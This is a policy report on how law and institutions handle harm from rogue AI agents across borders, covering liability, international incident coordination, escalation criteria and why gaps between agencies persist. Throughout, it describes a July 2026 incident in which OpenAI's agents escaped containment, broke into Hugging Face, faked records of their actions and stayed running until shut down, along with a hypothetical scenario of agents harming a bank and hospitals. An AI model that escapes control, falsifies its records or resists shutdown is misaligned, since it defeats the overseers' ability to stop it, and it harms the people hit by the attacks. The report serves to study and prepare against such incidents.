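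Nguyen and colleagues are persuasive about the July 2026 incident, because OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests. But they go too far in treating the agents' behaviour as simply the product of human decisions. No manager decided that agents should fake records of their actions. A court can hold OpenAI responsible without knowing why the agents did so, but an investigator who didn't ask would have little advice for the next developer.

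If a developer followed all the federal guidance and still lost control of an AI agent, it might not have been negligent. The people harmed could then get no compensation unless the law made developers pay regardless of fault.

### Compensation across borders

In the test scenario, the bank could sue in Germany, where it suffered the harm, and English patients could ask an English court for permission to sue a foreign company. Either could instead sue in California, where the developer is based. A Californian judgment would be much easier to collect, but suing abroad is expensive for a patient who missed one appointment.

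European and British courts normally use the law of the country where the damage occurred, so the bank's claim would probably fall under German law and the English patients' claims under English law. Courts in both countries are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness. A patient would have to show that the delay had made an illness worse. If the bank or the patients sued in California, the judge would first have to decide whether Californian or foreign law applied.

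If the developer had no money in Germany, the bank would have to enforce a German judgment elsewhere. A judgment from one EU country can be enforced fairly easily in another, which would help if the developer had a European subsidiary that was also liable. Otherwise the bank would have to ask a Californian court to recognise the judgment. California recognises many foreign awards of money, but its courts can refuse if the foreign court had no proper jurisdiction over the company. The law they use doesn't cover foreign fines.

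A 2019 treaty on enforcing judgments applies in the EU and the UK. The United States has signed it but doesn't seem to have ratified it. Even ratification might not help here, because the bank lost money and the developer made its decisions in California. In cases like these, the treaty mainly covers physical injury or damage to property, and only if the harmful act took place in the country whose court gave the judgment.

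The EU's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect but not negligence. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant may be able to sue its importer or European representative instead. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the rules, which cover only products put on the market or into service after that date.

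The directive would still help almost nobody in the test scenario. Only individuals can claim, which excludes the bank. Its customers could claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data, but not for a late payment alone. The British patients are outside the EU. A developer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive probably wouldn't cover a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

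The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make negligence claims easier, but the EU never adopted it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes both measures as attempts to fix a real weakness, the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside an AI system, but notes that the debate remains mostly national. Small cases can also be hard. When an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, the case raised questions about which court and which country's law would apply, though he never went ahead with it.

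Tran looks for alternatives in older industries, including nuclear power. Under the main nuclear liability treaties, the operator of a plant pays for an accident whether or not it was careless, and victims generally bring their claims in one country's courts, whose judgment the other members recognise. A similar treaty for AI would settle all three questions, but countries would have to agree on who counts as the operator when a developer runs a model on another company's computers. Nuclear accidents also have an obvious location, which harm from AI may not. Tran considers a global scheme unlikely while countries are competing over AI, and questions whether taxpayers should cover the risks of a private technology as they do with vaccines.

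### Many investigators or one

Having many investigators has some advantages. OpenAI can't end all the investigations by satisfying one agency, and a state can continue its own if the federal government loses interest. The investigators also have different powers. California could demand records that METR had not seen, and Congress can ask whether the law itself is adequate.

Each investigator is looking for something different. The FTC wants to know whether companies misled consumers, while Alabama has asked about oversight and safeguards, and nobody is required to combine the answers. The same company staff may have to answer questions from several sets of lawyers. Foreign authorities have no automatic right to see what US investigators collect.

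*How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) calls for the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. A Senate subcommittee could do this, but it doesn't have to publish a report, and its priorities can change when its chairman does. The FTC and state attorneys general often settle, usually without requiring the company to admit anything, and the evidence may then stay in the government's files.

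The existing inquiries aren't a good substitute for one investigator with full access and a duty to publish. They may well punish OpenAI, and they have already produced new information. But the public learned about the 80 incidents because California decided to sue. If the company had settled in October, the state could have kept that figure secret.

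## Which international body could coordinate a response across borders?

No international body has the job of coordinating governments when an AI system causes harm in several countries. Some existing bodies compare ways of testing AI models or keep records of incidents. Others can bring governments together quickly, but they were set up to deal with wars, financial crises or crime. International rules on nuclear safety and public health define when one country must warn the rest, and researchers have drafted similar criteria for AI.

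| Body | What it does today | Could it bring states together in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Agrees methods for testing AI models | It has no emergency role |
| OECD | Records AI incidents from news reports | It has no emergency role |
| UN technology office | Supports UN work on digital policy | Only informally |
| UN Security Council | Deals with threats to international peace | Yes, and it can bind them |
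| G7 | Coordinates seven rich democracies and the EU | Yes, but without China |
| Financial Stability Board | Coordinates financial authorities | Yes, for financial crises |
| Budapest Convention contact points | Pass urgent requests between police forces | No, each request links two countries |

### Bodies that measure and record

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024, has narrowed its work. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK institute as coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which was completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 and advises outside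 evaluators on choosing benchmarks, comparing results and drawing out a model's full abilities. The document does not cover what to do when a model escapes.

The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They cover every country in the test scenario, since Germany and Ireland belong to the EU, so the relevant experts may already know each other. But most of these institutes can't give developers orders even in their own jurisdictions, and China isn't a member.

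The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor processes more than 150,000 news articles a day but takes one to four days to process an event. The OECD doesn't check whether the articles are accurate.

The monitor's entry on the July 2026 incident, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, shows the limits of this method. An AI system classified the break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which is rather doubtful. The page carries a warning not to treat the entry as the OECD's official view. Such records help researchers find patterns later, but they would be little use to an official responding on the first night of an incident.

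### Bodies that could call governments together

The UN Security Council has the strongest powers. It can meet within hours, and its decisions can bind every UN member. But the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, can each veto a decision. The Council would also have to find that the incident threatened international peace, and a few days of failed payments and cancelled appointments might not qualify.

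The rest of the UN has forums and contacts but no authority over an incident. Its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies supports work on digital policy. The Global Mechanism on ICTs, a newer forum on security in cyberspace, has held its first substantive plenary, with a roundtable on AI that the UN's *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace* describes. The UN also keeps a directory of diplomats and technical staff whom governments can contact about a cyber incident. The directory might be the UN's most useful resource in the first hours, although whoever answers isn't required to act.

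The G7 has no permanent staff, and the country that holds its yearly presidency organises its work. Leaders or ministers can arrange a call the same day. They can agree on a common position, but each government has to use its own powers to carry it out.

The Financial Stability Board, which governments created in 2009 during the financial crisis, brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the major economies. It has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis but runs no system for reporting incidents. In the test scenario, its members could share information about the German payments disruption if it threatened other banks. The British hospitals would be outside its remit.

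The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, offers the most practical channel. Each member must keep a contact point open 24 hours a day. Suppose British police learn that an AI agent attacking a hospital is running on a server in Virginia. They can call the American contact, who can give technical advice and help get the cloud company to preserve the data. The company would have to keep it for at least 60 days, which gives the police time to prepare a formal request.

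These contacts help police collect evidence of a crime. Nobody in the network leads a joint response, and the treaty doesn't let one country order a shutdown in another. Ireland and Singapore, where the rest of the agent's servers are, had not ratified the treaty by early 2025.

### How countries warn each other of a nuclear accident

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government didn't warn its neighbours, and the rest of the world began to find out two days later, when a worker set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish power plant. Five months after the accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It works as follows:

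1. Each country names an authority and a contact point that others can reach at any hour. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps the list.
2. If an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, the country considers whether the release could cross a border and affect another country's safety.
3. If it could, the country must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It can reach those countries directly or through the agency.
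4. The IAEA passes the warning on to its members and other international organisations.
5. The country sends updates on matters such as the likely cause, the weather and its protective measures, and answers questions from the countries affected.

Gomez and colleagues point out that this duty depends on whether the harm could cross a border, not on how bad the accident is at home. The seven-level scale used in news reports was introduced four years later to inform the public. A country doesn't have to settle on a rating before it warns others.

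The IAEA can't force a country to comply. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no country has accepted responsibility.

### How countries report a disease outbreak

The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, have a test that officials can apply before they know what they are dealing with.

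1. National officials assess urgent reports of unusual illness within 48 hours.
2. They ask four questions. Is the impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?
3. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. Smallpox, wild polio, new types of human influenza and SARS skip the questions, so a country must always report them.
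4. The WHO can also start from news reports or other unofficial information. It asks the country concerned, which has 24 hours to send a first reply. If the country won't cooperate, the WHO can share what it knows with other governments.
5. The WHO's director-general consults a committee of experts and decides whether to declare an international emergency. The organisation then makes recommendations, which governments are free to ignore.

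In January 2020 the WHO declared an emergency over Covid-19, but governments responded separately. Chatham House attributes this partly to the WHO's lack of enforcement powers. Reporting an outbreak honestly can also harm the country that does it. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days.

### What would carry over to AI

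A list of contacts who answer at any hour would be easy to copy, as would the rule that a country should report before it has confirmed the cause. In July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whose it was. A rule that required the developer's name would have made its government wait a week. The WHO's freedom to use unofficial information would help in cases like the German wiki, which outside researchers revealed. The nuclear convention also lets a country share information in confidence, which would help if a warning described a software flaw that others could exploit.

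Private ownership of the evidence is harder to deal with. Governments can inspect the nuclear plants they license, and health ministries have laboratories, but the records of an AI incident belong mostly to the developer and the companies whose computers it used. A treaty requiring states to warn each other would achieve little unless each state also required its companies to report incidents to the government. Current laws require such reports for only some incidents. Each extra step between the company and the foreign victim would also delay the warning.

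There may be very little time to respond. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. The health rules allow 48 hours to assess a report and another 24 to pass it on. A warning that late might still help other countries look for the same agent, but it wouldn't help much with containment. Shorter deadlines are possible, but they would cause more false alarms.

Secrecy is also a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear accidents. Anyone with a detector can measure radiation that drifts across a border, but the victims of an AI agent see a break-in that could be the work of a criminal or a spy. A government may also want to hide how capable a model is, especially if its armed forces use it. The nuclear convention allowed for such concerns by keeping reports of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. An AI treaty would probably need a similar exception, which could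 cover some of the most dangerous systems.

Health officials can confirm smallpox with a laboratory test, but AI researchers still disagree about what counts as an incident. The WHO also has some idea of how well each country could cope with a health emergency, because countries report to it every year on 15 capacities, using 35 indicators. Gomez and colleagues found nothing equivalent for AI.

### A test for when to involve other countries

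Gomez and colleagues tried to write the missing test for AI. Five of the six researchers worked in a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, and the sixth was at The Future Society. They reviewed California's SB 53, the EU AI Act and its code of practice, and incident rules from fields such as aviation, finance and health. They considered 27 possible criteria and kept those that mattered to the decision, had a precedent and could work with incomplete information.

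Each incident ends in one of three ways. "Escalate" means mobilising other countries, "alert" means sharing information or offering help, and "discard" means no international action. The official works through eight criteria in order:

1. **Was AI a cause?** If it clearly wasn't, discard the incident. If nobody is sure, keep going and look for better evidence.
2. **Is the system in scope?** The researchers propose no exclusions, so every incident continues.
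3. **Does it need immediate escalation?** Escalate if an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if the weights of a dangerous model have leaked and nobody has confirmed their containment, or if the developer has no confirmed ability to correct or stop its system.
4. **Is it part of a pattern?** If a recent incident had the same root cause, add the harms together. "Recent" means about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar kind of use and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
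5. **How bad is the harm?** Identify the type of harm and rate it on a five-level scale. Escalate at level 4, "severe", or level 5, "catastrophic".
6. **Is it crossing borders?** Escalate if there is confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions. If harm is still spreading across a border, escalate when containing it requires action abroad or when the harm is irreversible. Otherwise send an alert.
7. **Will permanent damage affect other countries?** If so, escalate, even if the incident itself is over.
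8. **Was it a serious near miss?** Send an alert if the harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could happen elsewhere. Otherwise discard the incident.

The proposed immediate triggers are the most important difference from existing law, which mostly requires confirmed harm. They would prompt action before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

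They then tried the criteria on ten cases and varied some of the facts.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexual images of real people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
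| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated content | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Security researchers found an exposed database of AI agent accounts | Alert |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI was unknown | Discard |
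| Israel's armed forces reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The criteria worked best for distinct events in which AI's role was easy to trace, such as the espionage campaign, and badly for harm that builds up over thousands of conversations. The severity scale relies on countable harms such as deaths and financial losses, and the researchers call it "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm. The chatbot case escalated because the harm crossed borders, but a chatbot that people use everywhere will always meet that condition, so the criteria would trigger escalation constantly. The researchers suggest agreeing on a normal rate of harm and escalating when it rises sharply, as banks do with fraud.

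Missing information was a problem in nearly every case. Developers hold most of the useful records and seldom have to share them. The Russian campaigns were different. Intelligence analysts and journalists had pieced them together, and most of the incidents left no useful trace in any developer's systems, so AI companies would have missed the connection even if they had shared all their records with each other.

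Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* is a useful first draft, but its tests don't show that its criteria give the right answers. The same people designed and applied the criteria, tested only ten cases and had no independent verdicts to compare with theirs. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently. The study is also inconsistent in places. It proposes no excluded fields but discards the Israeli case because it is military. It says in one passage that the severity scale caught the Grok images and in another that the scale failed to. The next steps it lists are to walk through more incidents, agree on working definitions and map who holds which data.

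### The July 2026 incident as an illustration

The study came out three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so applying it to the break-in is an illustration and not one of the study's results.

AI agents clearly caused the break-in, so the outcome depends first on whether OpenAI had a confirmed ability to stop them. OpenAI could end any run it knew about, which arguably meets that test, but it did not find and shut down the last version of the model until 29 July. On a strict reading, its control was unconfirmed until then, and the incident should have gone straight to escalation when the company recognised its own agents on 20 July.

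On a more generous reading, the later criteria have to be considered. The damage at Hugging Face was probably below level 4, and outsiders can't tell whether it reached two jurisdictions because OpenAI hasn't named the cloud regions involved. But the break-in does look like a serious near miss, which would mean an alert. Agents with that much access could have done far more harm, and other developers later reported similar escapes.

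Either way, other governments would have heard something. California's emergency office, by contrast, decided that the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. But until 20 July, neither company knew enough to answer the question about the developer's control.

The test scenario is easier because it meets two conditions for escalation. The developer can't stop every copy of its agent, and people in Germany and Britain have been harmed. The researchers don't say whom the official should then call, leaving that question to later work.

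### Agreements kept ready for a crisis

Chatham House wants governments to settle such questions before a crisis. It argues that crises rarely produce new institutions and mostly speed up the use of existing ones. It therefore recommends that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now and leave the hardest disputes, such as enforcement and cost, until they are ready to bring the agreements into force. The agreements would fix the main obligations in advance and include separate parts that governments could choose to suit the crisis. Crossing an agreed "red line", such as an AI system's involvement in designing a biological weapon, could activate a particular part.

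Its example is a US-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. The draft was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. This shows that negotiators can prepare a text before countries agree to adopt it. But these negotiators weren't working in an emergency, and they were amending a treaty that every country had already joined, whereas no such treaty exists for AI.

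The think tank also compares three past crises. In the 2008 financial crisis, every major economy was suffering, people understood how it spread, and central banks already had the powers they needed. WannaCry, the malicious software that hit British hospitals in 2017, led to changes within Britain but little international governance, because "no institution had jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms". Covid-19 produced an improvised response and little lasting cooperation.

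Covid-19 is a difficult case for the argument because the health rules, contact points and emergency procedure already existed. Chatham House answers that the WHO was already weak and that governments disputed where the virus came from and which experts to believe. That is plausible, but it means a ready-made plan isn't enough if governments don't trust the body in charge of it. Chatham House also expects better cooperation when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally. The test scenario is unpromising by that standard because the victims are European and the companies are American.

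Chatham House proposes responding with teams of technical experts from allied countries and emergency hotlines between governments. It thinks the network of AI safety institutes is best placed to host these teams, because the institutes already work together and have agreements with developers. The network would need a new mandate, since it now concentrates on measurement. A team from allied countries might also get little help from Beijing if the model were Chinese.

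### The Paris Call and the UN's one-year deadline

Two appeals in November 2026 moved toward coordination across borders, but neither named anyone to run a response. One was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it. So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

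The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. Macron said they had also agreed to share alerts better after serious incidents. The companies promised ways to shut down their models and some outside testing, but the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. Government.nl lists the declaration as a diplomatic statement (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), so it probably creates no legal duties.

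The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. None of the five countries in the test scenario signed either. If the developer in the scenario were OpenAI, it would have promised to share alerts, but the governments of the countries where the bank, the hospitals and the servers are located would have made no such commitment.

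Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

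The next day Guterres told the Security Council which UN bodies could help, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a say, and an international scientific panel gives them the same evidence. Both could help governments agree on when to warn each other, but neither is an emergency service. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

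## Why do gaps between agencies stay open?

Gaps between agencies tend to last because an agency that leaves one open faces few consequences and can say the others were responsible. If it takes on a problem outside its usual work, it has to find staff and money, and people will blame it if the response goes badly. Legislators could reassign the work, but they often prefer to keep it divided, sometimes for good reasons.

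### The regulatory commons

*The Regulatory Commons* (2003), by the law professor William Buzbee, partly explains why these gaps stay open. In the tragedy of the commons, farmers who share a pasture let too many animals graze on it, because each farmer gains from an extra cow and all of them share the damage. In Buzbee's version, regulators who share the opportunity to deal with a problem fail to take it.

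Gaps between agencies stay open when several regulators could act, none has priority, and their remits don't match the problem's causes and effects. In the test scenario, an American company's AI agent causes harm in Europe.

When no agency is clearly responsible, people who want action don't know whom to ask. The German bank would complain to its supervisor and the British patients to their hospitals, so each office would hear only some of the complaints and might reasonably think the problem was small. An official who acted couldn't control the other regulators, whose decisions might make the effort useless, and could expect little credit. An official who waited would get little blame, because the problem wasn't clearly their job.

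*A Biotechnology “Regulatory Commons” Problem* (Foster and Swiney, 2021) applies that idea to Hawai‘i, where three counties passed their own ordinances on genetically modified crops. A federal appeals court struck the ordinances down in 2016, largely because state law already covered the subject. AI laws passed by American states face a similar risk now that a federal task force has orders to challenge them.

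According to Buzbee, a crisis that alarms the public can push inactive regulators into sudden and sometimes strict regulation, followed by another lull. The many inquiries into OpenAI since July fit that pattern, though most theories of politics would also predict more activity after such a famous break-in.

The theory best explains gaps where someone could act but has no duty to, or where nobody leads. It is less useful for explaining missing powers, such as CAISI's inability to order a shutdown.

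### Why legislators divide the work

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives several reasons why Congress assigns one problem to many agencies. Legislators may want different kinds of expertise, or they may split authority between two agencies as a compromise. Congressional committees also like to keep the agencies they oversee. Much of the division may be accidental, because each Congress adds powers to those already there, until the result is "something no one would vote for again". This last explanation seems to fit AI best, since most of the relevant agencies are older than the problem.

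Freeman and Rossi distinguish four ways of sharing authority. The AI examples in this table are illustrations and don't come from their article.

| How agencies share authority | Freeman and Rossi's example | A rough AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| They do the same job | The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce antitrust law | The FTC and state attorneys general can both pursue a developer that misleads consumers |
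| They do similar jobs in different fields | One agency covers most food, another covers meat and poultry | Bank and hospital regulators each deal with their own industry |
| They have different missions but must cooperate | Border police and wildlife managers work on the same land | The FBI wants a server kept as evidence, and CISA wants it working again |
| Each can block the others | Several agencies must approve a power line across federal land | Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a binding decision |

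Splitting similar jobs among agencies by field is especially risky when nobody is responsible for the whole. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators each supervised particular kinds of institution, and some risky firms were outside every regulator's remit. After the crisis, Congress created a council to watch for risks across the financial system but left most of the separate regulators in place.

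Freeman and Rossi conclude that merging agencies can move a dispute inside one department without resolving it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress combined parts of more than 40 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Disputes over drug trafficking investigations continued, and government auditors warned in 2009 that the confusion could endanger officers. A merger may still be an improvement in an emergency, because a department has a head who can settle the dispute.

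Freeman and Rossi generally prefer coordinating agencies to merging them. Agencies can consult each other, sign agreements or write rules together. But consultation may come too late. When the US ocean agency raised environmental concerns about drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, the agency that approved the drilling had apparently already made its decisions. Agreements can also go out of date, and they work best when the agencies already mostly agree. Where conflict is high, Freeman and Rossi think someone above the agencies may have to step in. The tools they describe are mostly for making policy over months, so they would help agencies prepare for an AI incident more than respond to one.

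### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau published the classic defence of overlap, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, in 1969. It begins with a flight that developed a rudder problem, which the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau argues that an airliner is reliable because it has more parts than it strictly needs, and that government agencies can be reliable for the same reason.

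Landau, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), notes that a few extra parts can make a system many times more reliable. According to another passage, in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), an organisation with the bare minimum of parts couldn't detect its own mistakes. Landau also warns managers against fixing a procedure before they understand the problem. That is a reasonable worry about AI emergencies, because governments have seen so few.

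The July 2026 incident gives Landau some support. OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had its own detection system and noticed it.

### Two models of six agencies

Landau's argument depends on the parts failing independently. Farnam Street quotes an example from Jonathan Bendor's book *Parallel Systems*, in which a car has separate brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, a car with two circuits loses both one time in 100, and a car with three loses all three one time in 1,000.

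Suppose six bodies watch for signs of a rogue AI agent, and each has a 20% chance of missing them. If their mistakes are unrelated and only one body needs to notice the signs, the chance that all six miss them is 0.2^6, or about one in 15,600.

The calculation is wrong if the bodies share a weakness. A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, points out that adding backups cannot reduce the chance of failure below the chance of an event that disables them all. If all six bodies rely on the developer's report, and the developer has a 5 per cent chance of not noticing the problem, they will fail together at least 5 per cent of the time.

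The argument for overlap between agencies assumes that an agency that sees a problem will act on it. Ting (2003) objects in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* that earlier work on overlap took agencies' behaviour as given and so ignored the temptation to leave the work to others.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models that temptation as a game. Each of *n* players, here agencies, decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. An agency that acts loses *c*. If at least one agency acts, all of them gain *b*, which is larger than *c*. If nobody acts, nobody gains anything. The values of *b* and *c* are the same for every agency.

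Let *q* be the chance that any one agency stays out. An agency that acts is sure to end up with *b* − *c*. An agency that stays out gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 agencies all stay out too, so on average it gets *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). If one of these were larger, every agency would choose it. For agencies to be willing to do either, the two must be equal:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1))

Cancelling *b* from both sides and dividing by *b* gives *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The chance that all *n* agencies stay out is *q*^*n*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

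Suppose the burden of acting is a fifth of the benefit of success, so *c*/*b* is 0.2. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI agencies, so the figures below are only illustrative.

| Number of agencies | Independent mistakes: all miss the warning | Volunteer's dilemma: a given agency stays out | Volunteer's dilemma: nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.447 | 0.089 |
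| 6 | 0.000064 | 0.725 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.836 | 0.167 |

The two models happen to agree when there are two agencies, but their results move in opposite directions as more are added. In the volunteer's dilemma, a single agency always acts, because success is worth more than the cost of acting and nobody else will do the job. With six agencies, each stays out nearly three-quarters of the time. However many agencies there are, each gains only *b* − *c* on average, which it could have had by acting.

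Asking for volunteers and then choosing one doesn't solve the problem. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, found that larger groups are still more likely to have no volunteers, even if only one volunteer has to do the work. Larger groups can do better if volunteers share the work and the burden on each falls quickly enough as more of them join. *Let George Do It* notes that many large groups have overcome this kind of free-riding in practice.

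Experiments give the model only partial support. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. About 85 per cent of those who thought they were the only listener went for help during the seizure, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear it. The other listeners were recordings, but if five real people had each had a 31 per cent chance of helping, independently of one another, the chance of nobody helping would have been about 16 per cent, close to the 15 per cent for a lone listener. So believing that others were listening made each person less likely to act, but the results don't suggest that having more listeners made help much less likely overall. For AI agencies, it is safer to conclude that adding more may not help than that it will do harm.

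The independent model better describes how agencies notice a problem. A bank supervisor and a cyber agency already monitor their own systems, and passing on something odd takes little effort. The volunteer's dilemma better describes decisions that are optional and risky for the agency that makes them, such as asking a cloud company to suspend a large customer and taking the blame if hospitals lose their records. The volunteer's dilemma also assumes that each agency knows about the problem and has the power to act, which may not be true of any agency in the test scenario.

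An enforceable duty to act would make it more likely that at least one agency acts. If an agency that stays out loses 0.15*b* whatever the others do, perhaps through a budget cut or a public reprimand, the net loss from acting falls from 0.2*b* to 0.05*b*. The chance that none of six agencies acts then drops from 0.145 to about 0.027. If the penalty were larger than the loss from acting, every agency would act, and they might interfere with each other.

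The game also has better outcomes, in which one particular agency acts and the rest stay out. Diekmann (1993) notes that players usually can't reach them without coordination. Naming a lead authority in advance is one way to coordinate.

### Rehearsing an attack by rogue AI

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises test how officials might behave in a crisis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025 and used the same basic scenario. The 50 participants, in groups of 11 to 14, included 17 current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

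The participants played the senior officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president. In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. By then, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled and that were spreading around the world.

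The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to treat it as an act of war and prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They didn't think the United States could do both. But they found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

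In every session, participants wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to coordinate with the companies that ran them. When they needed a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on Homeland Security's standard list of sectors. They said the country had no plan for responding to such an attack and lacked the means to carry out a response.

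The seven key issues in RAND's report don't include who should lead, probably because the exercise's design had already settled that. The participants all belonged to one committee, a facilitator ran the meeting as national security adviser, and the president would make the final decision. Nobody had to work out whether the FBI or CISA should call the developer. The exercises therefore suggest that a government with a clear chain of command may still be unable to act, but offer little evidence about disputes over authority. The scenario was also far more extreme than the July 2026 incident, and RAND chose the participants for their experience, not as a representative sample.

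The Athens Roundtable in December 2025 dealt with authority more directly, though its session on AI incidents was a discussion and not a rehearsal. Experts from 12 countries took part, including people from AI companies, AI safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO. The Future Society reports their concern that "ambiguity about authority during times of crisis wastes critical time". Incident plans often go untested, whereas the nuclear and aviation industries have to hold regular exercises. The recommendations, which include named leaders and explicit thresholds for using emergency powers, had notable support among participants but don't represent a consensus.

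The session also identified a reason to keep the gap between technical expertise and enforcement open. AI safety institutes see models early because developers choose to cooperate, and developers might stop if the institutes could punish them. A government may therefore prefer to leave its best technical experts without enforcement powers. The Future Society proposes formally connecting the institutes to regulators that have those powers.

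### One lead or several

Speed is the best argument for having one lead. In *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Weesie (1994) studied a version of the dilemma in which players can watch each other and must decide how long to wait in the hope that somebody else will go first. The delay hurts everyone. Against agents as fast as those in the July 2026 incident, even a few hours of waiting for someone else to act could do serious harm.

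A single lead agency is also easier to blame, which removes the excuse Buzbee describes. An agency that knows it will have to explain a failure has a reason to ask for staff and run exercises beforehand.

One reason to divide authority among several agencies is to guard against capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. When authority is divided, companies have to lobby more offices, so capturing all of them is harder. State attorneys general, for example, don't answer to the White House task force that the FTC's chairman helps lead. Capture is probably a smaller danger in the first hours of an emergency, when companies have little time to lobby, than it is later, when officials decide whether a developer may restart its model.

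Having several agencies involved can also provide second opinions. Britain had a lead department for pandemics, but its plans were still mainly for the wrong disease. Freeman and Rossi cite Richard Posner, a judge who opposed centralising US intelligence agencies after the 2001 attacks and wanted them to compete instead. In RAND's scenario, a single agency that wrongly blamed China could have started a war.

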